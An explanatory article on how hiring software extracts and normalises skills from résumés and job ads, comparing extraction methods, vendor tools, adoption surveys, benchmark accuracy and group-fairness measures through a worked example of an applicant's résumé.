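# Skill extraction from résumés and job ads: reliability and bias in hiring decisions

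## What is skill extraction, and where does it enter a hiring decision?

Skill extraction is the task of finding the skills that a text states or implies. In hiring, the texts are résumés and job ads, and software uses the extracted skills to match, rank or reject applicants. Much of this happens inside an applicant tracking system, the software in which an employer stores applications and moves them from one stage of hiring to the next. These systems build a profile of each candidate, as *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes, and newer tools also use large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, to extract skills and employment histories.

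Extraction comes early in this process. Otani, Bhutani and Hruschka (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Human Resources*, call it an upstream task and job matching a downstream one. Any skill that extraction misses is therefore unavailable for matching. Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, warn that a system can treat a candidate unfairly while it builds the profile, before any ranking takes place.

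Skill lists could also replace cruder filters. The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are ‘hiding’ candidates from recruiters* (2021) recommends that companies filter applicants on the skills they would bring rather than on what they lack, such as a college education. This works only if the software identifies those skills correctly.

### One job ad and one résumé

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A food wholesaler posts this ad:

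> Accounts assistant. You will reconcile bank accounts, process invoices, and use spreadsheet and statistical software. Good communication skills essential.

Dana applies with a résumé that contains these lines (SPSS is a statistics program):

> Accounts clerk, 2021–2025. Reconciled bank statements and processed supplier invoices. Built monthly reports in MS Excel and SPSS. Answered customer queries by phone.

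The software first has to extract the text from Dana's file, and this step can fail. According to *Talent Fit*, a help page for Jobvite's matching tool, a PDF résumé works if it is a text PDF, which would exclude scanned pages. When extraction fails, Greenhouse, another vendor of hiring software, labels the applicant "Needs manual review", and a person has to look. Workday's HiredScore, which grades applicants from A to D, gives no grade if the file format is unsupported, according to Workday's *Concept* page on those grades. The payroll and HR company ADP shows "Not available" in place of a rating, and its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Notice* (2026) lists a poor-resolution PDF as one cause. Applicants who have opted out of the AI rating get the same label, so a recruiter cannot tell a bad scan from an opt-out.

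Suppose Dana's text comes through intact. The extractor, which may be anything from a word list to a language model, then marks spans. A span is the exact run of words marked as one skill. The ad holds five skills, though the extractor has to split "spreadsheet and statistical software", which is a compound skill, a phrase in which two skills share a word. (Some vendors leave this to the recruiter: Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* advises turning "Experience in Python and AWS" into two separate criteria.) In the résumé, a careful human reader would mark six spans: "Reconciled bank statements", "processed supplier invoices", "Built monthly reports", "MS Excel", "SPSS" and "Answered customer queries by phone". Say the extractor marks only four: "Reconciled bank statements", "Excel", "SPSS" and "Accounts clerk", which is a job title.

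What counts as a skill is partly a matter of convention. *Deep Learning-based Computational Job Market Analysis* (Senger, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews competing definitions and settles on two. Hard skills are teachable, measurable professional abilities, mostly technical, such as reconciling accounts. Soft skills are the personal, social and intellectual competencies that people need to work with others, such as communication. Research groups apply the distinction differently even when they start from the same source. The paper cites one group that combined hard and soft skills under a single label and another that kept them separate. A skill is implicit when a text shows it through a described task without naming it. Dana's résumé, for example, never mentions communication but shows it by listing answering customers by phone.

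The next step, normalisation, maps each span to one standard entry in a skill list, so that different wordings count as the same skill. Without it, Dana's "Excel" would not match the ad's "spreadsheet software". The skill list is often a taxonomy, a standard, structured list of skills and occupations. The European Union's public taxonomy, ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), is run by the European Commission and free to use. It describes 13,939 skills and 3,039 occupations in 28 languages. The United States has a public counterpart, O\*NET, and some companies, including LinkedIn, keep their own. Expert-built taxonomies are expensive to maintain, as Otani and colleagues point out, and they become outdated. The latest ESCO version, published in December 2025, was a minor update that improved translations and cleaned up concepts but added no new entries. A skill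 that employers have only recently begun to ask for may have no entry.

Normalisation works well for Dana. The bank statements in her résumé and the bank accounts in the ad map to the same entry, Excel maps to spreadsheet software, and SPSS to statistical software. "Accounts clerk" matches no skill and is dropped.

The next step, matching, compares the two lists to score how well a candidate's profile fits a job's requirements. For Dana, the software matches three of the five required skills, or 60%. It marks invoices and communication as missing, although her résumé shows both.

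How Dana's 60% score affects her application depends on the employer. Sorting by score puts her below everyone with four matches, while filtering at 80% removes her from the list. Ashby lets recruiters sort applicants by the percentage of criteria met, filter by the result on any criterion, and then act on the filtered group in bulk. Workday calls its HiredScore grades the most efficient way to screen and suggests listing the top grades first.

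Vendors generally present this as help for a human decision. Greenhouse's tool neither rejects nor advances anyone automatically, and ADP sets no cut-off and keeps every application visible. But a visible application can still sit at the bottom of a list of 600. Roy and colleagues point out that a screening system can influence which applications get attention, and how candidates look to the recruiter, even when the recruiter keeps all formal authority.

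### Comparing lists or judging the whole résumé

Dana's case follows the classic design, in which software compares one extracted list with another. Workday sells one such feature, Candidate Skills Match. According to its setup guide, Workday's *Steps*, the feature scores each application by how similar its skills are to the job's, and employers can display columns headed "Skills Matched" and "Skills Not Found". A recruiter who checked those columns against the résumé could at least spot an error like the missing invoices.

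A language model can also judge the whole résumé without first extracting a list of skills. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a tool that does this in the applicant tracking systems JazzHR, Lever and Jobvite. The software strips identifying details from the résumé, then prompts a language model to act as a recruiter and compare the résumé with the job description. The model returns a yes or no on fit, with an explanation of strengths and points to clarify. Employ stresses that the tool uses no formula or checklist. This design could well help Dana, because the model's input includes her sentence about invoices. But nobody can trace the verdict back through a list of skills, and the explanation is a weak substitute, since Roy and colleagues found that language models screening résumés often gave justifications that didn't match their decisions.

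Many products combine the two. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a tool in which a language model extracts skills from the job description and gives each a weight, which the employer can change. The model then extracts the applicant's skills and maps them to the job's. A fixed formula turns that mapping into a score and one of five outcomes, from "Excellent Match" to "Not a Match". PageUp emphasises that the formula is consistent and repeatable, but also acknowledges that the model's output can vary, so only the final scoring step is consistent.

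ADP's tool extracts experience, job titles and skills from the résumé and the job ad, uses language models to measure how close the two documents are in meaning on each, and combines the three results into one weighted rating. Ashby's tool uses a model to mark each of the recruiter's own criteria as met, not met or undecided, without a general skill list.

These products also treat implicit skills differently. PageUp maps a skill only where the résumé contains explicit textual evidence of it, so Dana's communication skill would probably not count. Microsoft tells applicants on its careers site that its tool extracts the skills they mention and infers others from their work experience and education. It shows applicants the result and encourages them to edit it.

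### How many employers screen with AI

SHRM, the American professional association for HR staff, has the best current figures on employers. In its December 2025 survey of a panel of HR professionals, 27% reported that their organisations use AI in recruiting, and 39% reported its use anywhere in HR, rising to 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees. These percentages are approximate, because the panel is unweighted and SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. The 27% covers every recruiting use, including résumé screening and writing job posts, which SHRM (2026) lists among the common ones in a recap of a March forum. The share of these organisations that screen résumés with AI is therefore at most 27% and probably lower. The share of applicants who encounter such a tool may well be higher than the share of organisations that use one,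 since the largest employers adopt AI most and receive the most applications.

Other surveys report much higher figures. HR.com's *Future of Recruitment Technologies 2025-26* (2025) reports that 63% of organisations use AI in hiring, but only 14% use it extensively. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), from a company that sells hiring software, puts its use for résumé screening at 43% among more than 3,100 hiring managers. The résumé-building company Resume Genius (2026) reports 58% among 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members. In another survey for Resume Genius's 2026 Hiring Insights Report, 35% of 1,000 managers said their companies use AI to screen or rank applications (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). Since one firm got both 35% and 58% for nearly the same activity, the figures depend heavily on the wording and the sample. Surveys of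 managers also count people rather than companies, so a large company can appear many times.

The claim that 90% of employers use AI to screen applicants should carry no weight as evidence of AI screening, because the figures that seem to be behind it measure other things. Codreanu's *AI reshapes hiring* gives a typical version, credited to the World Economic Forum, in which more than 90% of employers filter applications automatically and 88% use AI at the first stage. The 90% probably comes from a survey reported in ITPro's *Automated hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates*, in which 90% of employers used automated systems to filter or rank candidates at the start. Such a system could be a rule that drops anyone with a gap in full-time employment, which requires no AI. In the same report, 88% is the share of employers who agreed that their systems screen out qualified high-skilled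 candidates. It is also the share of respondents in a 2025 McKinsey survey who reported regular AI use in at least one business function, which need not be hiring.

### Are the skills right?

The standard measures of accuracy in skill extraction are precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of extracted skills that are correct. Recall is the share of skills present in the text that the system finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

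Dana's résumé has six skills, and the extractor marked four spans. The number of correct spans depends on the matching rule, because the extractor marked "Excel" where the human reader marked "MS Excel". Exact match counts this as an error because it requires the whole span to be the same, while partial match accepts the overlap.

| Scoring | Correct spans | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
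| Exact match | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Partial match | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.60 |

The extractor's output is the same in both rows, so an F1 score means little unless you know which rule produced it. The score also depends on who decided that there were six skills to find. Senger and colleagues found that a hiring expert, a crowd worker following guidelines or the company that posted the ad may make this decision, and that some studies do not report who made it.

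F1 also gives every miss the same weight, but some misses matter more to Dana than others. Missing "Built monthly reports" doesn't change her score, because this ad doesn't list reports, but missing the invoices lowers it by a fifth.

### Is the ranking right, and is it equal across groups?

A ranking can be bad even when skill extraction is perfect. Workday's page on grades gives the example of an ad that asks for a master's degree and ten years of experience, where the recruiter prefers a grade C candidate with a bachelor's degree and eight years of more relevant work. This can happen without an extraction error, because the requirements were a poor guide to who would do the job well. Matching validity is how well the requirements identify those people. It is harder to judge when the standard comes from the employer's own history, because agreement with past decisions is evidence of a good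 ranking only if those decisions were good. This problem can arise with the grading tool described in Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined*, which employers can set to learn from their past recruiting data.

Group fairness is another separate property. One of its two common measures is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In ADP's internal test on more than 48,000 résumés, the selection rate was 81.2% for women and 83.4% for men, so the impact ratio for women was 0.974.

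In a paired-résumé audit, auditors submit résumés that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the name. Any consistent difference in the results must then come from that signal.

A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If software ignores names but misses more skills in résumés by people writing in a second language, a paired audit that swaps only the names will find no difference, while the impact ratio for that group may fall. Conversely, a tool that marks down a group's names may still show a ratio near 1 if that group's applicants are better qualified.

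## How do skill extractors work?

Skill extractors fall into four types: rules that look up terms in a list, semantic matching, word-by-word tagging, and large language models that write out the skills. They differ in what they need to run, what errors they make, and whether a person can trace a result back to words in the text. The line "Built monthly reports in MS Excel and SPSS" from Dana's résumé illustrates these differences. A careful reader finds three skills in it: reports, Excel and SPSS. The studies behind these designs mostly tested extraction alone, and used job ads more often than résumés.

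### Looking up terms in a list

The simplest skill extractor searches a text for phrases from a list. If the list includes "Excel" and "SPSS", the program finds both in a résumé that mentions them and records their positions. It misses "Built monthly reports" unless someone has added that phrase to the list.

Commercial systems also normalise the skills they find, matching different phrases for a skill to one standard name. *Large-Scale Occupational Skills Normalization for Online Recruitment* (Hoang, Mahoney and colleagues, 2018) describes SKILL, the extractor of the American job site CareerBuilder. To build its list of skills, the company's engineers collected phrases from more than 60 million résumés and 1.6 million job ads, removed noise such as city names, and used Wikipedia to identify variants of the same skill. The list maps 39,000 phrases to 26,000 standard skills, so looking up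 "java" returns "Java (Programming Language)".

For a new document, the software joins neighbouring words into phrases and looks each one up. That isn't enough, because many terms have several meanings. "Stock" belongs to cooking and to finance, and "NLP" can mean natural language processing or neuro-linguistic programming. SKILL therefore checks whether a term's usual companions are also in the document. Each entry carries 200 related phrases, with a weight for how close each one is, and the score is:

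relevance = (sum of the weights of related phrases found in the document) ÷ (sum of all 200 weights)

The programming language C scores higher for a résumé that contains "C++" and "Visual C++" than for one that contains "automata theory". Because no résumé contains more than a few of the 200 phrases, the raw scores were low, with a median of 2%. The engineers rescaled them to a range of 0 to 1 and kept terms that scored at least 0.7.

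Filtering by score can also remove genuine skills. SPSS on a clerk's résumé has few related skills near it, so it could score below the cut-off. Hoang and colleagues include a sample résumé that lists Git and Windows as technical skills, but neither appears in SKILL's output. Either the list lacked them or the filter dropped them.

Looking up skills in a list needs little computing power and no labelled examples, but people have to keep the list current. Each result can be traced to exact words in the text. The method typically errs by missing skills when the applicant's wording isn't on the list. *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (Sun, 2026) describes such methods as interpretable and efficient but brittle to paraphrase.

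### Comparing meanings as vectors

Semantic matching is an attempt to solve the paraphrase problem. An encoder, a small language model, turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software encodes every taxonomy entry once and stores the results. It then encodes each new sentence and compares it with all the stored entries by cosine similarity:

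cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Real encoders use vectors of a hundred numbers or more.

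Suppose Dana's line scores 0.74 against "spreadsheet software", 0.69 against "statistical software", 0.62 against "present reports", 0.61 against "write reports" and 0.35 against "bake bread". A cut-off of 0.6 returns the first four skills, including "present reports", which Dana never claimed. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 removes "present reports" but also removes "write reports", a skill Dana has. No cut-off can exclude the first and keep the second, because "present reports" scores higher.

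Matching would assign a nearest skill to every sentence, even one about the pension scheme, so these systems usually filter out sentences that don't describe skills first. The system in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) does this for American job ads. Its filter marked about half of the sentences from 213,000 ads (2.78 million of 5.34 million) as skill statements. The system then compares only those with ESCO, using cosine similarity.

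With a match found this way, a recruiter can see that Dana's line produced "write reports" but not which words in the line led to it. If the encoder averages the vectors of the individual words, the software can partly solve this problem by showing how much each word contributed.

### Choosing from 13,939 labels

Semantic matching can label whole sentences instead of spans. The software gives each sentence none, one or several labels from a fixed set, a task called multi-label classification. When the set is all 13,939 ESCO skills, researchers call it extreme multi-label classification.

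An advantage of this method is that it can label a sentence with a skill the sentence never names. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, give the example of an ad that asks for the ability to publish in leading international journals. This implies English and academic writing, but a lookup or a tagger would miss both because neither phrase appears in the ad.

An encoder learns to match sentences to skills from labelled examples, and few exist. Decorte, Verlinden and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Multi-Label Skill Extraction Training using Large Language Models*, point out that labelling by hand is slow with some 14,000 possible labels, and that no annotator knows every field the ESCO taxonomy covers. They instead gave a language model one ESCO skill at a time and asked it to write ten job-ad sentences that would require that skill, so they knew the correct label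 for each sentence in advance.

Their first prompt worked for only 73% of skills. In the other cases the model's output said that there was too little information about the skill, or that no ad would be likely to ask for it. Adding ESCO's description of the skill, and explaining that the ads were hypothetical, raised the share to 99.5%. This produced 138,000 pairs of skill and sentence. A manual check of a subset found about 94% of the pairs accurate, which would leave roughly 8,000 wrong ones. Some sentences are odd rather than wrong, such as one for the railway skill "shunt inbound loads" that describes shunting as physically demanding but doesn't ask for the skill.

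Chen and colleagues used this approach at scale to study how firms' AI capability affects the skills they ask for. Their data were 14 million online vacancies from Chinese listed firms, posted between 2018 and 2022, and each went through four steps:

1. A trained model cuts the ad into sentences. Punctuation alone won't do, since Chinese job ads use commas, semicolons and line breaks interchangeably.
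2. A classifier drops sentences without skills, such as "Bachelor's degree or above".
3. Paired encoders, one for sentences and one for ESCO skill descriptions, place both kinds of text in the same vector space.
4. Each sentence receives the skills whose cosine similarity to it exceeds 0.6, up to a maximum of five.

To train the encoders, the team had the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 write ad sentences for every ESCO skill at beginner, intermediate and advanced level. Training then minimised this quantity for each sentence s:

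loss = (1 − cos(s, k⁺)) + average over wrong skills k⁻ of max(0, cos(s, k⁻) − 0.5)

Here k⁺ is the skill the sentence was written for, and each k⁻ is a randomly chosen skill that doesn't fit. If the right skill has a similarity of 0.8, it adds 0.2 to the loss. A wrong skill at 0.7 also adds 0.2 (before averaging), while a wrong skill at 0.3 adds nothing because it is already far enough away. Minimizing this loss over the whole training set pulls matching texts together and pushes the others apart, which is why the method is called contrastive learning.

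Sun, who co-wrote the vacancy study, describes a closely related version in more detail. DeepSeek was prompted to act as an experienced writer of recruitment ads. It generated sentences for single skills and sentences that combined two skills from the same ESCO group, because random pairs produced less natural text. It also generated sentences with no skill, about salary or company culture, to train the filter. On real ads, the filter wrongly discarded 67 of 500 sentences that contained a skill, so those skills were lost before matching began. The full system's most common error was missing a skill, followed by choosing a wrong one and then by choosing a label close to the right one.

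If the language model writes synthetic sentences in stereotyped phrases, the encoder can do very well on similar sentences and poorly on real ads, a known weakness that Sun also describes. These sentences all imitate ads, so a vendor has to test the encoder on résumé language, such as "Built monthly reports in MS Excel and SPSS", before relying on it for résumés. Errors also matter more in hiring, because a hiring tool has to get one person's résumé right, while Chen and colleagues needed averages over millions of ads, where some errors cancel out.

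### Tagging each word

Supervised tagging keeps the span. A model trained on labelled sentences gives every word one of three tags: B for the beginning of a skill, I for inside one and O for outside. A perfect tagger would label Dana's line like this:

| Built | monthly | reports | in | MS | Excel | and | SPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | I | I | O | B | I | O | B |

The software then joins each B with the I's that follow it, which gives "Built monthly reports", "MS Excel" and "SPSS". Each result is a run of the applicant's own words, so a recruiter can see it highlighted in the résumé. A word can carry only one tag, so two skills that share a word end up in one span.

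Labelling the data takes the most work. SkillSpan, a widely used English set, covers 265 job ads, and according to Senger and colleagues, three domain experts drafted and revised its guidelines over several rounds. In *Joint Extraction and Classification of Danish Competences for Job Matching*, Li and Lioma (2024) avoided that work by automatically labelling 217,661 sentences from ads and candidate profiles on Jobindex, a Danish job portal, using searches for exact ESCO phrases.

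Labeling sentences by phrase search takes little effort, but the test sentences were labeled the same way, so a high score partly means that the model agrees with the dictionary. If the model correctly tagged a skill that the dictionary lacks, the test would count it as an error.

Li and Lioma's model also sorts each span into one of 37 ESCO groups, or into a catch-all for terms outside ESCO. These groups are too broad for matching Dana's Excel to an ad's "spreadsheet software", so a matching tool would need another step to find the exact ESCO entry.

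Taggers typically get the edges of a span wrong, as when they shorten Dana's "MS Excel" to "Excel", or miss phrases unlike those in their training data. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Job Skill Extraction via LLM-Centric Multi-Module Framework*, report that taggers perform well in the field they were trained on but are brittle when the industry or language changes.

### Asking a language model to write the list

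A large language model can extract skills when prompted to list the skills in a sentence, one per line. This requires no phrase list and, in the simplest case, no labelled examples. For Dana's line, the model might return "monthly reporting", "Microsoft Excel", "SPSS" and "data analysis".

Only "SPSS" appears word for word in the résumé. The model reworded the mention of reports and spelled out "MS". No recruiter would mind these changes, but a program that searches the résumé for the exact phrases will not find them. "Data analysis" is harder to judge, because building reports in a statistics program may well involve it, but Dana may have just pasted figures into a template every month.

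Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Skill Extraction in the Job Market Domain using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, with two output formats. In one, the model listed the skills, and in the other, it copied out the sentence with marks around each skill. In both, it tended to correct typos and spacing, so the text it extracted no longer matched the source. The team's software repaired common mismatches by rule. When that failed, it sent the answer back to the model with the mistakes pointed out, up to three times.

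With no examples in the prompt, 26.5% of sentences in the list format and 12.9% in the copying format still had no usable answer after the third retry. Including about ten worked examples cut this to 3.5% and 2.3%. The study treated each failed sentence as having no skills. A hiring tool that did the same would show an empty list for a qualified applicant, and the recruiter could not tell that a formatting fault was the cause.

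Software can detect badly formatted output more easily than wrong content. Nguyen and colleagues examined 60 sentences that the model got wrong. In up to 36% of them, it had extracted career terms that aren't skills (Dana's "Accounts clerk" would be one), and in 20% it had extracted text unrelated to skills or careers. Language models can also produce skills that the text doesn't support at all, which researchers call hallucination.

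One defence is to make the model show where each skill came from. In *Skill-LLM*, Herandi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on labelled sentences) to return each skill together with the word on either side. For Dana's Excel this would be "in MS Excel and". When a word appears twice, its neighbours show which occurrence is meant. In an ad that mentions "work in the office" and "operate office equipment", only the second "office" is part of a skill. If the software can't find the skill and its neighbours in the text, the model has made an error. A few outputs were still unusable because a bracket was misplaced or the model reached its length limit.

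Li and colleagues fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and add similar labelled sentences and ESCO definitions to each prompt. The model tags each word as the beginning of a skill (B), inside one (I) or outside (O). A fixed program then rejects impossible sequences, such as an I straight after an O, along with skills that don't fit the text or the taxonomy. It then prompts the model to try again. Removing fine-tuning cut the SkillSpan score by more than half, while removing the retrieved examples and definitions made almost no difference. The main comparison left out the checking program, so those scores don't show whether it helps. That comparison was against GPT-3.5 and two small open models, and the strongest current models may well make fewer formatting errors.

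A program that accepts only words found in the résumé will remove hallucinated skills, but also every implicit skill, such as Dana's communication. A vendor could instead let the model name skills in its own words but require it to quote a supporting line from the résumé for each one. Software can confirm only that the quotation is real, but a recruiter can read it and judge whether it supports the skill.

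### Why vendors still use rules and small models

Running a language model on every application costs money and time, and each retry adds to both. Li and Lioma's tagger takes up about 430 megabytes and processes a job ad in 0.73 seconds. A model the size of Qwen2.5-14B, with 14 billion parameters, needs some 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 65 times as much. Decorte and colleagues, half of whom work at the HR software company TechWolf, argue for using the large model only to write training sentences for a small encoder, which then processes each new document.

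Their other reason is that a phrase list always gives the same output for the same résumé. A language model may not, as PageUp acknowledges of its own tool. Herandi and colleagues report that even slight changes to a prompt can alter the results unpredictably. Developers can set a model to choose its most likely answer each time, as Nguyen and colleagues did. But the provider of their commercial model updates it regularly, which they list among the limits on reproducing their results. An employer asked to explain a past rejection may find that the model behind it has since changed.

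Keyword and tagging methods can make the same mistake every time. Chen and colleagues compare two requirements, "proficiency in Python and R for data analysis" and "proficiency in relevant software for data analysis". These methods would count three skills in the first and one in the second, although the jobs may demand much the same. By the same logic, an applicant who lists tools by name will always score higher than one who describes the work. Defenders of rules can answer that a missing phrase is easy to find and quick to add, while nobody can correct a single skill inside an encoder. But a gap can be fixed only if somebody notices it, and applicants rarely learn which of their skills the software missed.

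This argument matters more for a system built on a single method than for one that combines several. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (2026) reports on a research competition in which the two best entries for matching résumés to jobs both combined methods. The runner-up, QTPride, used a language model to sort each résumé and job description into structured fields. It then ranked candidates by full text, work experience and links in ESCO, and merged the rankings. The competition scored matching, and the leading entries differed from the rest in several ways, so their success can't be credited to better skill extraction alone.

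## How accurate are skill extractors on job ads?

The best published extractors reach an exact-match F1 of about 0.65 on SkillSpan, a widely used English collection of job ads. On other collections, scores range from under 0.2 to over 0.9. The scores vary partly because the software differs, but also because people labelled the collections by different rules and researchers count matches differently. These scores measure only how accurately the software extracts skills, not the validity of matching candidates to jobs or fairness between groups.

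### How people labelled SkillSpan

Zhang, Jensen and colleagues (2022) built the *SKILLSPAN* benchmark because earlier work was hard to check. Of the 14 studies they reviewed, two had released their data and none had released its labelling guidelines. *SKILLSPAN* contains 391 English ads with about 12,600 labelled spans. The ads came from a large general job platform, a national labour agency and the job board of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. The public version has only 265 ads because it leaves out those from the general platform.

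The annotators used two labels. "Knowledge" is something a person has, such as Python or a driving licence. "Skill", in this narrower sense, is something a person does, such as training new staff, or an attitude, such as "proactive".

Zhang and colleagues call their annotators domain experts, but their appendix describes three people aged 25 to 30, one with a background in linguistics and two in computer science, and does not mention recruiting. All three labelled the same 101 ads, and their majority vote became the test labels. The other 290 ads, used for training and tuning, each had only one annotator.

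To measure agreement, the team used Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 to 0.75, up from about 0.6 in the first rounds. By a common convention this is "substantial" agreement, but they still disagreed more than the word suggests. For example, two annotators who each mark a fifth of the words in an ad would agree on 68% of the words by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.72. The other 9% are words that only one of them marked, 4.5% for each, so each annotator skipped more than a fifth of the words the other marked.

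Disagreement between annotators limits what any score on the benchmark can mean. A model that copied one annotator perfectly would still lose points against another. Majority voting reduces the problem in the test labels, but only one person labelled each training ad, so a model trained on those ads also learns individual annotators' habits.

Some apparent labeling errors are disagreements about the annotation rules. Herandi and colleagues cite the line "DevOps Engineer (CI CD Cloud Docker Jenkins)", which has no labels in SkillSpan, as a faulty annotation. But under the SkillSpan guidelines, annotators leave out skills that appear in a job title, so the annotator probably followed the rule. A recruiter would still want the software to extract Docker from that line, and a tool that did so would score lower against SkillSpan's labels.

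### From 0.60 to 0.65

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to tag spans, and it reached an exact-match F1 of 0.58 on the test ads. JobBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on 3.2 million unlabelled sentences from job ads, scored 0.60 overall, with 0.64 for knowledge and 0.56 for skills. F1 on one-word skills was only around 0.40 in two of the three sources, and the team suspects this is because words like "passionate" may or may not state a requirement.

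The best later score that Herandi and colleagues list is their own, 0.65, from a fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The gain came entirely from the knowledge label, which rose to 0.74, while skills, at 0.54, scored slightly below JobBERT. Their test also differed from JobBERT's because they used the public version of the dataset, which leaves out the general job platform. On the tuning data, JobBERT had the most trouble with knowledge on that platform, scoring 0.50 against 0.65 on Stack Overflow. Part of the improvement may therefore come from an easier set of ads.

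Language models given only a prompt and a few examples did far worse. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.28 on a sample of at most 350 SkillSpan sentences. For exact spans, training on labelled sentences mattered much more than model size.

### One system on six collections of ads

More recently, Li and colleagues tried to close that gap with SRICL, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B system. In April 2026 they reported an average F1 of 0.42 for exact match and 0.65 for relaxed match across six public collections of job ads.

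They left supervised taggers out of the main table, saying that these are trained and run differently. That is a weak reason, because SRICL is itself fine-tuned on labelled sentences. Nguyen and colleagues had already published scores on the same six collections for ESCOXLM-R, a supervised tagger with extra training on ESCO. The comparison looks different with those scores included. All scores are exact-match F1, and the GPT-3.5 column uses the copying format with similar examples in the prompt.

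| Collection | Ads | Words per skill | Supervised tagger | SRICL | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayfullina | English, soft skills | 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Gnehm | Swiss German, IT | 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SkillSpan | English, mixed | 3.6 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Green | British, mixed | 2.7 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Kompetencer | Danish, mixed | 3.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| FIJO | French, insurance | 9.7 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
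| Average | | | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The supervised tagger beats SRICL on all six datasets, usually by a wide margin. These results contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that SRICL is competitive with supervised taggers. SRICL beats GPT-3.5 on average but does worse on Green and FIJO, although Li and colleagues write that it outperformed GPT-3.5 on Green.

In the relaxed half of the results table, the row for the Llama version of SRICL exactly repeats the exact-match row of a different model, so the relaxed scores for single collections are not safe to quote. Li and colleagues also report the small effect of removing retrieval inconsistently. Their text gives a rise of 0.04 to 0.05 in the skill-level F1, but their table shows 0.007 on SkillSpan and none on Sayfullina. They add that retrieval helped the system find more skills on SkillSpan but somewhat lowered its precision.

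### What makes one collection harder than another

The length of the skills affects accuracy more than the language of the ads does. The tagger's second-best result is on Swiss German, well above its scores on two of the three English collections. Gnehm consists largely of the names of technologies, and a one-word name leaves little room for error about where it starts and ends. In FIJO the average skill is almost ten words long, and a system that misses one word fails the exact match. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5's results, where F1 was highest for skills of one or two words and fell as spans grew longer.

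Scores also depend on how researchers chose the test sentences. The Sayfullina collection started from snippets that contained a soft skill from a fixed list, so almost every sentence has one. In SkillSpan, 84% of the test sentences have none, and a system loses precision every time it marks something in one of them. A score of 0.92 on Sayfullina is therefore a poor guide to how a tool would handle a whole ad, which includes paragraphs about things like the company and the holiday allowance.

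Training data is a third factor. Kompetencer follows the same guidelines as SkillSpan but has 778 training sentences against 4,800, and its score is 13 points lower. Some of that gap may be because Kompetencer is in Danish, but these data can't separate the two effects. FIJO has only 399 training sentences and 49 test sentences, so a few answers could move its score by several points.

A tagger trained in one language can also fail outright in another. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 20,000 sentences from Chinese ads for *Chinese-SkillSpan* and ran the English JobBERT on them, and it scored below 0.01. An employer is unlikely to choose an English tagger for Chinese ads, but one that recruits in several countries should ask for scores in each language.

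### Turkish ads, from span to ESCO entry

The tests described so far only score how well extractors find skill spans, but matching also needs normalisation, which links each span to a standard skill. Arslan İltüzer, Özlü and colleagues (2026) scored both steps in *Leveraging LLMs for Turkish Skill Extraction*. They work for the Turkish job site Kariyer.net and labelled 4,819 spans in 327 of its ads. ESCO has no Turkish version, so they translated it with ChatGPT and corrected the entries their ads needed by hand.

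On the spans alone, supervised tagging won. A Turkish BERT model reached an exact-match F1 of 0.64, and the best of six language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reached 0.57. The prompt made a large difference to the language models:

- Without examples, they scored between 0.15 and 0.26.
- With up to ten fixed examples, the same for every sentence, none scored above 0.32.
- With ten examples that the software picked for each sentence, by finding the most similar labelled sentences, Claude rose from 0.26 to 0.57. GPT-4.1 stayed at about 0.20.

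The order reversed when the team scored the whole process, from marking spans to matching them with ESCO skills. For each span, software retrieved the ten closest ESCO entries and GPT-4o chose among them. The best combination, with Claude marking the spans, found 56% of the ESCO skills that the annotators had assigned to each ad, compared with 37% when BERT marked them. Claude still reached 53% without examples in its prompt, so choosing examples carefully, which had doubled its span score, made little difference here.

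The 56% figure measures recall, which does not penalize a system for returning extra skills. This favors models that list more skills and may explain some of Claude's lead.

Arslan İltüzer and colleagues offer another explanation. Their annotators marked short keywords, such as "machine learning", while Claude tended to return longer phrases that resemble ESCO's wording. But when the team put the annotators' own short spans through the same retrieval and choice steps, the right entry ranked first 68% of the time. Short spans can evidently be linked, so BERT's 37% must have some further cause that the study doesn't identify.

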